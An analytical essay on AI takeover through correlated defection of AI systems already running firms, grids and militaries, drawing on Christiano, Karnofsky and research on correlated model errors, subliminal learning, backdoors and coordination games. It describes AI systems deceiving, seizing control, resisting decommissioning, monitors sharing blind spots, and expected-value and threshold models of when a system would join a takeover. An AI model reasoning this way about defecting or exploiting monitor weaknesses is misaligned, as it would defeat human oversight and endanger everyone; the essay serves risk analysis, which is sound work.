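# Correlated Defection of AI Systems That Already Run Economic and Military Functions

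## The argument that takeover could start from jobs AI already holds

In an AI takeover, AI systems decide what happens in the world and people can no longer overrule them. In the familiar version, one very capable system escapes its developers' control and hacks its way to power. In correlated defection, many AI systems that people have already given the work on which power depends could stop serving people at about the same time. These systems would not need to hack into anything, because they would already be doing that work.

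In the workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023) described a scenario in which AI systems design and run warehouses, factories and data centres. They write the large majority of new code, make most trades, run most investment firms and handle complicated lawsuits. They also design and operate robots, and would fight a war if one broke out. People still working in these fields rely on AI systems to find out what is going on and what to do about it. Since hardly anyone can follow what the systems do, other AI systems do most of the monitoring, and ordinary law enforcement too. Christiano did not think any of this was bad in itself, since hopeful stories about AI also have good systems keeping bad ones in check, but it means that humanity is trusting all of those systems at once.

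A *delegated role* is a job with real authority or control that people have handed to an AI system. A *misaligned* AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train a modern system instead of writing its aims into it. They repeatedly adjust a large network so that its behaviour scores better on some measure, and a system can score well without having the aims they intended. *Defection* is an AI system's deliberate departure from its job, by refusal, sabotage or seizure of control. Defection is *correlated* when many systems defect in the same period, either from a shared cause or because each expects the others to join. If one warehouse system stops shipping, people or other systems will deal with it, but it is much less clear who would respond if all the warehouse systems stopped and so did the systems that would have dealt with the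 problem.

### Christiano's 2019 story

Part II of Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a sudden breakdown and is the argument's best-known source. Part I describes a slow decline, in which AI systems keep getting better at hitting measurable targets that are poor proxies for what people want.

In training, developers search through an enormous number of possible ways for a system to behave and keep the ones that score well. Christiano supposed that some of these would be influence-seeking, meaning that the system would try to gain and keep control over what happens, whatever else it was after. An influence-seeking system that understands its situation has every reason to do its training tasks well, since that is how it gets influence, so developers cannot tell from a good score which kind of system they have. Christiano said he did not know how often training would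 produce such systems. He was worried because influence is useful for a great many aims, while the intended aim is one narrow target. He was somewhat reassured because training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending.

Screening AI systems helps less than one would hope. If people give more responsibility to the systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get responsibility. Having AI do the screening doesn't remove the worry, because the screeners come out of the same kind of training.

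In this scenario, AI systems do their jobs well for a long time, making money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company might run off with the money, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources when people try to decommission it. People understand the danger in a general way, but the remedies are expensive and the small failures can be fixed. Meanwhile, society comes to depend on the systems so much that it could not recover from what Christiano called a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems go wrong together, with or without intent.

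Until this point, an influence-seeking system did best by cooperating with existing institutions, but from then on its position after a collapse may matter more to it than staying in good standing before one.

Christiano expected a shock to come next, such as a war between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that would be the first moment at which recovery was impossible. A few AI systems go wrong in response. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems into conditions unlike anything in their training. Those systems go wrong as well, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. Up close, this might look like any other breakdown of a complicated society, but afterwards the survivors share the world with capable influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot get rid of.

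He also described a bloodless version. As armies, police and bureaucracies automate, leaders come to depend on a complicated system for control. One day military leaders give an order and find it ignored. They panic and order a strong response, but that runs into the same problem, and "at that point the game may be up".

### Malfunction, refusal and seizure

The cascade in this story mixes very different kinds of failure. Christiano knew this, and he saw no clean line between a system whose target has broken down and one that was never pursuing the target. Distinguishing the two still helps in judging the argument. In a hypothetical case, AI systems allocate a country's electricity.

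In a shared malfunction, a faulty update makes all the AI systems running a power grid misjudge demand at the same time, causing a blackout that none of them intends. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, the failure of several components through one shared cause. However bad it gets, the systems do not work against the repair crew. In a refusal, the systems stop doing a job they could still do. Withholding electricity gives them *leverage*, the harm or bargaining power that comes from ceasing to cooperate. In a seizure, the systems lock out the operators, send power where they want it and oppose anyone who tries to take the grid back, though the lights may well stay on. Sabotage, such as wrecking the equipment that a human crew would need, can accompany either refusal or seizure.

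Only refusal and seizure count as defection, but a malfunction can lead to them, as in the 2019 story, where each system that fails by accident makes defection safer for the rest. Leaders may also find it hard to tell the three apart. A general whose order goes unanswered does not know whether a network is down, a system has refused, or someone else has taken command.

### The missing armies

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, complained in a comment on the 2019 essay that its phrasing "systematically misleads readers" into imagining a takeover without robot armies. As Shulman understood the scenario, every capable army would be robotic by then, so in a conflict with AI systems humanity would face military force it could not overcome. He cited a Vox write-up by Dylan Matthews that took "influence" to mean influence over people's opinions and described the aftermath as a broken society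 still taking advice from persuasive machines.

Christiano mostly agreed. He wrote that control of the military was a central example of what he had meant by influence, and that Part II was "more like Terminator" than the write-up suggested. He also accepted that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he did not want to emphasize the robot army, because he expected AI systems to act soon after they could succeed, and there are easier ways to succeed than winning a clean war against a united humanity. He thought stressing that war would make unity look like a solution when it would only delay a takeover. He stood by the ignored order as an accurate picture. Shulman granted that AI systems could act earlier, but held that either way they would end up controlling the means of coercion, and that readers should be told this.

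Shulman seems right about this, because force determines whether the rest of the takeover can be reversed. Soldiers, police and officials who can still carry out or refuse orders when other controls have failed form a *human enforcement backstop*. They can walk into a data centre and cut the power. Anyone who makes the argument without including force needs to explain why these people wouldn't do that.

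### Karnofsky's version

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) argued that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumed systems about as able as a person working remotely from a computer, so that the case would not depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Using a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, and supposing that such a system arrived around 2036, he calculated that the computing power used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware, which would let their number grow.

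Companies and governments then use the copies everywhere, including to make senior business decisions, run fleets of cars and robots, and perhaps operate military drones and aircraft. The systems are hostile but usually behave well, which allows their numbers and power to grow. They are "mostly waiting for an opportunity to team up". Karnofsky compared them to a population on the eve of a civil war, whose members avoid isolated attacks that would fail and wait for a chance to rise together.

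Karnofsky's scenario, unlike Christiano's, needs no outside shock. Karnofsky also didn't think wide deployment was strictly necessary, since the systems might set up a headquarters of their own somewhere safe from shutdown. But he asked readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and he left the reasons for later essays. His answer to a common objection, that many rival owners of AI would balance one another, relies on the same assumption. A balance of power fails if the AI systems side with each other against their owners, but whether they would do so is disputed. The essay supports only the conditional claim that AI systems could win if they tried together.

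### The premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Wide delegation.** AI systems hold delegated roles across firms, infrastructure, armed forces, police and government.
2. **Misalignment in many systems.** Many of the systems in those roles have unintended aims that taking power from people would serve.
3. **Simultaneity.** Those systems defect in the same period.
4. **Insufficient capacity to recover.** People cannot restore what they need, or regain control, before the loss becomes permanent.

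Wide delegation depends on how many jobs AI systems do that people could not take back at short notice. Assistance does not count, because an officer who drafts orders with an AI system can still draft them without it. In early 2023 Christiano thought that if every system trained by deep learning turned on humanity at once, people would "probably be OK". AI has spread a long way since then, though least obviously into the control of weapons. Steckler (2026) once commanded a US military company with roughly $400 million of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, he argues that AI agents could disable virtually none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid, because people operate the equipment, lock it up and keep it offline. This is strong evidence about armed forces today, but it is less relevant to firms and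 utilities. Whether it applies to future armed forces depends on Steckler's further claim that militaries replace their equipment very slowly.

Christiano considered misalignment the striking premise. He found it unremarkable that AI systems could take over if they all wanted to, and he expected this to become true even in the futures he was optimistic about. He gave two ways they might come to want to. A system that has learned to get high scores may find that the surest way to get one is to control the scoring. Or a system with some unrelated aim may behave well in training so that its developers leave that aim alone. He put his conclusions at "tens of percent" rather than very likely. The argument also needs a particular kind of misalignment, because a misaligned system that would love to control its own computer for just thirty seconds would reveal itself early and with little harm.

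There is recent evidence of AI systems deceiving people who stand in their way. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts Christiano's description of a case from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude. An agent posted malicious code on a public software site to complete its challenge, then had a second agent pose as a user of the product to persuade the human maintainer that the request was reasonable. The agent was still pursuing its assigned challenge, so the case shows a willingness to deceive but is little evidence of any wider aim.

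Christiano pointed out that attempting a takeover makes sense for one system only if the others will try too, so simultaneous defection requires either a flaw that many systems share or a reason for each to expect the others to act. The researcher Richard Ngo raised the main doubt in the comments on *What failure looks like*, arguing that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so should want to police one another. He noted that every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, and the world might not recover, yet nobody expects this to happen. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that military commanders in China's warlord era had done something similar without much coordination. Ngo still doubted that things would go wrong in this particular way, though he thought coordination was fairly easy to imagine if single AI systems had the power of countries.

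Whether people could recover from losing a service depends partly on whether its *restoration time* is shorter than its *buffer time*. Buffer time is how long people can go without the service before the damage becomes severe or permanent, and restoration time is how long it takes to bring the service back to the minimum they need. Restoration depends on the *manual fallback*, which is the people, skills, tools and records needed to run the service without its automation. Unlike systems that have merely malfunctioned, systems that have defected may deliberately prolong the repair and make it unclear who is to blame. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems could recruit human allies, and that when a government moved to shut AI down, people in the street might not know whether AI or the government was the problem.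 The *decisive threshold* is the level of delegation beyond which correlated defection would defeat any human attempt to regain control. A *warning shot* is a failed or limited defection that reveals the danger, and it is useful only while people can still respond to it.

The four premises depend on each other, so it would be a mistake to estimate a separate probability for each and multiply them. More delegation makes recovery harder, and the harder recovery is, the more attractive defection becomes to every system considering it. If the misalignment premise is false, defection is no longer a risk, but a society that has delegated this much could still suffer a shared malfunction it cannot repair.

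### The 2026 warning

On 9 November 2026 Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as explaining that AI systems would be in charge as humans are now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would lower it by slowing development. A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He was speaking as a private citizen, though he had recently joined OpenAI's board. These are one expert's judgements, and he did not derive them from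 the premises above.

Christiano's main short-term worry, in the passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that AI development is becoming automated, which is not really the story he told in 2019. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario, which starts in one company. A swarm of agents gains effective control of the AI company that built it, copies itself out, takes over internet infrastructure and then overthrows the US government. Christiano had allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that broad deployment becomes less likely the faster AI improves, and that the same problems would then play out inside a laboratory. So the evidence for very short timelines raises the risk of takeover but makes takeover from jobs AI already holds less likely, because there is less time to hand over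 those jobs. The two routes can still combine. Cotra, whom Steckler quotes in order to disagree, imagines a rogue swarm running an AI company at a time when governments and militaries "may fully depend on these systems".

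## Why many AI systems could fail at the same time

If AI systems failed independently, many of them would almost never fail in the same period. Engineers have long known not to assume independence, because one shared cause can add more to the risk of simultaneous failure than all the separate causes combined.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten AI systems has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, so the expected wait for such a year is far longer than the age of the universe.

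The beta-factor model is the simplest way to add a common-cause failure. It splits each system's failure probability, p, into two parts. A fraction β comes from a cause that hits every system at once, and the rest comes from causes peculiar to each system. The chance that all n systems fail is then roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

With p at 1% and β at 10%, the shared cause contributes 0.1%, or one year in a thousand, which is 10^17 times the figure for independent failures. A second system cuts the chance of total failure from 1% to about 0.11%, and the next eight only bring it down to 0.10%. Adding more systems after that has almost no effect, so reducing the risk much further requires a smaller β or p.

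The average number of failures is about one system every ten years whether β is zero or 10%, so someone who counted failures for a few decades would probably see no difference.

The model is crude because it assumes that a failure hits either one system or all of them. Finer versions give separate probabilities to groups of two, three and so on. The model also describes backups, where trouble starts only when all of them have failed, whereas a takeover might need only most of the AI systems. In nuclear power plants, engineers can use operating records to estimate how often shared failures occur, and these failures are the main reason that redundant equipment is unavailable. AI systems in delegated roles have no comparable record, so the best one can do is look at the possible shared causes.

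### Copies of one model

Many AI systems are copies of the same model. A developer trains the model once and customers run thousands of copies, so any flaw left by the training is in every copy. The copies don't behave identically, because they have different instructions and information and their outputs are usually partly random. But they tend to respond to the same unusual situation in the same way, and using one copy to check another is a poor way to catch a flaw they share.

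Business use of AI has become concentrated among a few developers. *2026* (2026), a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates each developer's share of company spending on building models into their own software. It puts Anthropic's share at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. Their combined share rose from 88% a year earlier to 95%. Spending shares somewhat overstate the concentration of use, because open-source models, which are cheap to run, receive 4% of the spending but do 19% of the work.

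The business-payments company Ramp records what its customers buy, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the sample at more than 85,000 US businesses. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Four lines of models, two from each company, took 69.5% of the spending. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both companies. Earlier in the year, 16% paid both, according to *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). Access to a second developer's model gives a business some protection if the two models fail differently.

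Financial firms and their regulators buy AI models from the same developers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of industry respondents and 48% of regulators in its survey used OpenAI's models. A flaw in those models could affect a bank and its regulator at the same time.

None of these figures is a count of roles delegated to AI systems. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two leading developers' revenue. By that account, these are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies, and their engineering teams do most of the spending. This is good evidence of concentration in software work, but we can infer very little from it about power grids or armies.

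### Different models with similar training

A company that buys AI systems from three developers may not get three independent systems, because the developers train on much of the same public text, use similar architectures and then adjust their models with similar kinds of feedback.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, make the same mistakes. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

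On that second set, having the same developer raised the match rate by about seven percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about eight. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those two factors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so a buyer who chose those two for variety would have got almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

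Good models agree a lot simply because they are usually right, so a fair measure has to subtract that. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

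which gives 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. If the two models in the example agreed on 91% of questions, κ would be 0.5. Their own version, called CAPA, also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes.

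In another experiment, nine models marked the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One judge ranked a small model from its own family above a rival's better model. If AI systems do most of the monitoring, as in Christiano's scenario, a monitor could pass another system's mistakes without any collusion, because it would have made the same mistakes itself.

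How much of this similarity is real depends on how often independent models would agree. They would often give the same wrong answers, because some questions are hard and some wrong answers are tempting. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reworked the comparisons used by Kim's and Goel's teams, giving each possible answer its own level of difficulty. Most of the agreement beyond what independent models would show disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than independent models would.

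Jo and colleagues then showed that the correction can hide a real similarity. When they applied it to OpenAI's models alone, which presumably share much of their training, the models seemed unrelated. Without other developers' models for comparison, the method attributed all the shared mistakes to hard questions. The correlation reappeared as they added those models. They could not tell whether the shared mistakes across the full set came from real similarity or hard questions, so this report does not assume either explanation.

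This dispute may not matter much to somebody relying on backups, because all ten systems have failed whether the cause is a hard case or a shared flaw. But it affects what we can infer from the failures, since a mistake that any competent system would make isn't evidence of a common flaw. A similar doubt applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would vary only with the outcomes.

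Question difficulty does not seem to fully explain why models make the same errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well each pair's text compressed together, as a clue to how similarly the two models produce text. They then predicted which pairs would share wrong answers on ten unrelated families of tests, using the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On all ten, pairs that produced text more differently shared fewer errors. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, and groups of five models chosen for this kind of difference gave about 10% fewer wrong answers.

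### Models trained on other models' output

Developers often train one model on text written by another because it is a cheap way to pass on abilities. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes this as routine for open models, which learn from a few leading ones. The student model can pick up the teacher model's errors. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that it can also pick up traits that don't appear in the text, an effect they called subliminal learning.

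*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before the training.

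Cloud and colleagues saw hidden traits pass from teacher to student mostly when both models started from the same base model. They explained that copies of a base model begin with identical internal settings. Under certain conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher on any data moves the student's settings toward the teacher's, so the student also picks up the trait. That would limit the spread of hidden traits to a single family of models.

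The confinement is incomplete, at least in very small models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and the student had in common. They counted the runs in which the student favoured the animal more than every control student did, and measured how much its preference rose in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
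|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting settings, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting settings and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Results from larger models are less alarming. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two families of models, OLMo and Qwen. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it vanished when they retrained the entire student model instead of using the usual method, which trains only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer from full retraining.

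*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that student models can acquire learned abilities and backdoors from unrelated data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. Backdoors are closer to what correlated defection would need than a preference such as a fondness for cats, since a trigger that reached many systems on the same day could activate the behaviour in all of them. On present evidence, the main danger is among one developer's models, when the company trains several from the same base and uses each to help train the others. Transfer between developers looks weak, but the question is still open.

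### Common suppliers and common shocks

Unrelated models may still run in the same data centres. In the Cambridge survey, the three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of the industry. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three outside cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, while the top three outside model providers accounted for only 44% of the model providers. So a bank that buys from two AI developers may find that both depend on one cloud company. Their systems may also share the software that connects models to their tools, or a security product installed on every machine.

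A failure at a supplier stops the AI systems that depend on it or corrupts what they receive, even if none of them is misaligned. Concentration also has an advantage, because a supplier that runs thousands of systems can repair them or shut them off from one place, but only while people control the supplier.

The remaining cause is an event that puts every system in unfamiliar conditions at once, like the war or disaster in Christiano's 2019 story. Training rewards behavior that worked in the situations it covered. A war changes the situation for the systems that route freight, price insurance and allocate electricity at the same time, and a flaw that had never mattered in any of them may then matter in all of them. A long clean record should therefore reassure people less than it does, because the measured β looks like zero in years without such a shock.

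Financial trading offers a small-scale example. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that models that gave trading signals without communicating still leaned the same way. It also cites evidence that orders for shares in hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, as one would expect if traders using the same models were making the same mistakes. In a panic, such systems could all sell on the same news, and the fall in prices would be further bad news for each of them.

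### Safety methods with the same weaknesses

Developers combine several methods to keep a model's aims in line, a strategy called defence in depth, and hope that at least one will hold. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) suppose that ten methods each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 10^-10. If they are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, and nine of the methods add no protection. The beta-factor model covers cases between these extremes, with β as the share of each method's failures that come from a common cause. If β is only 10%, all ten would fail together about 1% of the time.

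Dung and Mai then examined which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven alignment methods. Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train models. In the first, people rate the model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer. In the second, an AI system rates the answers according to written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will generalise beyond the supervisor's mistakes.

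According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail if

- capabilities rise very far or very suddenly,
- the model learns early on to fake good behaviour,
- narrow training on something harmful, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave broadly,
- judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it, or
- good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

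The second and third methods could also fail if the AI systems involved collude. So the three cheapest layers have nearly the same holes.

Other methods have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and Dung and Mai think this could expose a model that fakes good behaviour. Representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, might work under several of the conditions that defeat debate. Neither solves dangerous generalisation to new situations, which threatens all seven methods except Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but have no goals of their own. Scientist AI would probably be less capable, so companies have a strong reason not to use it.

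These judgements come from two researchers who call their analysis exploratory, and some are shaky. They write that AI systems trained by iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a task into pieces for weaker AI systems, may be prone to deception and collusion, but their summary table lists the method as safe from both. They also left out monitoring and other controls that operate after training. And two methods that are both vulnerable to deception won't necessarily fail together, since deception may occur in only one of them.

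Even so, the argument applies across companies as well as to the layers around one model. Rival developers use much the same cheap methods, so a problem those methods miss at one company has a fair chance of being missed at another. Many models that otherwise have little in common could therefore end up with misaligned aims.

### From shared mistakes to shared aims

Nearly all the measurements above concern mistakes, so they are evidence about shared malfunction. Defection is deliberate, and inferring it from shared mistakes takes several more steps. For example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a law exam question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. That option presumably looked correct, so the overlap gives little reason to think the models share goals.

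Subliminal learning comes a little closer to a shared aim, because it passes a preference from one model to another. But even in a model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same, a preference can depend heavily on circumstances. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that liked wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instruction throughout. With that instruction, the trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. The figure was 12.9% with no instruction and 19.9% with an instruction that called it ChatGPT, compared with 8.9% before this training. Copies of a model working in a bank, a port and a ministry have very different instructions. For the copies to act together, an aim would have to persist under all of those instructions, or some common event would have to trigger it in every copy.

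Copies of an AI system can have identical aims and still have conflicting interests. If training has taught every copy to want a high score for itself, two copies that manage rival firms are opponents, much like two people who both want to be president. Each might cheat at the first opportunity, but neither would gain from the other's success.

A low correlation between models' errors would suggest less risk of simultaneous accidents, such as blackouts and bad trades, but it would be very weak evidence about the risk of takeover. Models that never make the same mistake could still all be misaligned in ways that lead to defection. If gaining influence helps achieve a great many aims, as Christiano feared, two systems with entirely different errors and final aims might both have reason to want people out of the way.

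Better evidence would come from observing whether models from different developers take unauthorised opportunities for gain in the same situations, and whether they still do so under different instructions. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a real case of such behaviour, but it involved only one developer's agents. Tieman and Markou cite it as an example of near-identical agents failing together, because hundreds of them joined in harmful activity that no operator had approved and few refused. But the agents were also in contact with each other, so the case doesn't show how much of their behaviour came from what they had in common and how much they picked up from one another.

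## How AI systems could come to defect together

Shared aims would not be enough to make AI systems defect at the same time, because each system's actions also depend on what it expects the others to do.

### Two stable situations

In his 2023 talk, Christiano argued that a society run by AI systems could settle into either of two equilibria, in which no system gains by changing course on its own. In one, people are basically in control and every system behaves, since the others would crush any that didn't. In the other, people have lost control and every system defects, because the systems that used to deter it are defecting too. The systems could have the same aims in both, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that they want what people want.

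He compared this to a human revolt or coup and described three ways to get from the first equilibrium to the second. An outside shock, such as a war, could make it harder for people to notice and correct problems, and strange behaviour would stand out less. A cascade could also begin when a few systems decide that a takeover would probably work and start misbehaving. That would make human control look weaker, so more systems would join in, each taking over its own small part of the world. Systems could also deliberately signal to one another that it is time to act, as human rebels do.

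Signalling is risky for the system that goes first, because the listener may be loyal or a monitor posing as a rebel. The three routes also combine easily. A war might lead a few systems to misbehave, and their misbehaviour would signal to other systems even if none of them meant it to.

### The defection cutoff

The choice facing one system is simple enough to write down. Suppose it gains V if a takeover succeeds and loses L if the attempt fails, while staying loyal is worth zero. If it puts the chance of success at p, defecting is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than zero when

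p > L / (V + L)

If V = 15 and L = 5 (invented numbers), the cutoff is 25%. A system with these stakes would join an attempt it expected to fail, as long as the attempt had at least a one in four chance of success.

Loyalty is probably worth something, though. If it is worth W, the cutoff rises to (W + L) / (V + L), so W = 5 would double it to 50%. Ngo's point that the most influential systems have the most to lose means that W is large for them, but it may not stay large. A system has little to lose by defecting now if it expects its owners to replace it next month, or if its company is collapsing in a war.

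The formula also assumes that a loyal system gets nothing if the others win. If a takeover would also benefit the systems that took no part, each would rather let the others take the risk, a familiar problem for human revolutionaries.

Human power affects the decision through p. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of success rises in proportion to the share of systems that defect. If people are strong enough that a revolt is certain to succeed only when 80% of the systems join, a system with a 25% cutoff waits until it expects 20% to take part. If people have handed over so much power that 20% would be certain to succeed, the same system waits only until it expects 5% to take part. This is why Christiano thought the equilibrium with people in control would become less stable as takeover got easier.

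Whether there are two equilibria depends on what the systems know. In economic models called global games, people decide whether to join an attack on a regime without knowing exactly how strong it is. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), which fits such a model to coups, explains that this uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium, where each person attacks if their own information passes a cutoff. In the textbook version, where everyone has a slightly different but accurate estimate, the regime falls if the share of attackers needed to topple it is below one minus the cutoff. With a cutoff of 25%, AI systems that all wanted a takeover would defect together once three quarters of them were enough to win. More delegation could then cause a defection without any change in what the systems want.

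But copies of one model that read the same news might have almost identical estimates, which would make both equilibria possible again. Which one they reach would depend on what each copy expects the others to do.

### How one threshold can stop a cascade

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), shows how a cascade depends on the differences between the people in a crowd. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. At that point the benefits of joining start to exceed the drawbacks, so someone with a low defection cutoff would also have a low threshold.

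Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

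In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

Suppose the 100 members of the crowd that stopped at one are AI systems. If people become slightly weaker, so that every threshold above zero falls by one, the thresholds become 0, 1, 1, 2 and so on up to 98, and all 100 systems defect. It would be unwise to rely on the gap in the thresholds that stopped the cascade. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in what individuals do makes the outcome less sensitive to a single changed threshold, because somebody eventually joins early and bridges the gap. The outputs of AI systems are usually partly random, so the same could happen with them.

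Copies of one model would probably all have the same threshold for defecting. If each of 100 copies defects only once ten other systems have, none of them moves first and nothing happens. But if ten other systems defect, or seem to because of an accident, all 100 copies follow at once. A population of copies is therefore less likely than a varied one to start defecting on its own, but more prone to sudden collapse.

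### Coups as coordination games

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argued that coups are coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*), rather than battles won by the stronger side or elections won by the more popular one. Officers in Ghana told him that they took the side they expected to win, for their own sake and their soldiers', and that their politics had little to do with the choice.

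This explains why coup plotters seize the radio station, and why the most effective thing they can broadcast is that they have already won. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) retells Singh's account of the 1991 Soviet coup. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's camp, but Yeltsin's people persuaded the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the coup in great numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

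If AI systems chose sides like the Ghanaian officers, a system that cared how it fared and expected people to lose would have reason enough to join a takeover, even if it wasn't very hostile to them. Any system that saw military leaders' orders ignored, as in Christiano's 2019 story, would have some evidence that people were going to lose. This also gives people a defence, because misaligned systems have good reason to keep working if they expect people to stay in control.

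Orbach thinks Singh went too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases are from Ghana, and his data leave out everything before 1950. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, both sides assumed that soldiers would not turn on Hitler while he lived. When he survived the bomb, the plot collapsed even though the plotters kept claiming the army's support. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a television station, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases suggest that claims of victory fail when everyone knows most soldiers are loyal, or when the other side can still be heard. For AI systems, the equivalent would be training that made most of them reliably loyal, and evidence of that loyalty that the other systems believed.

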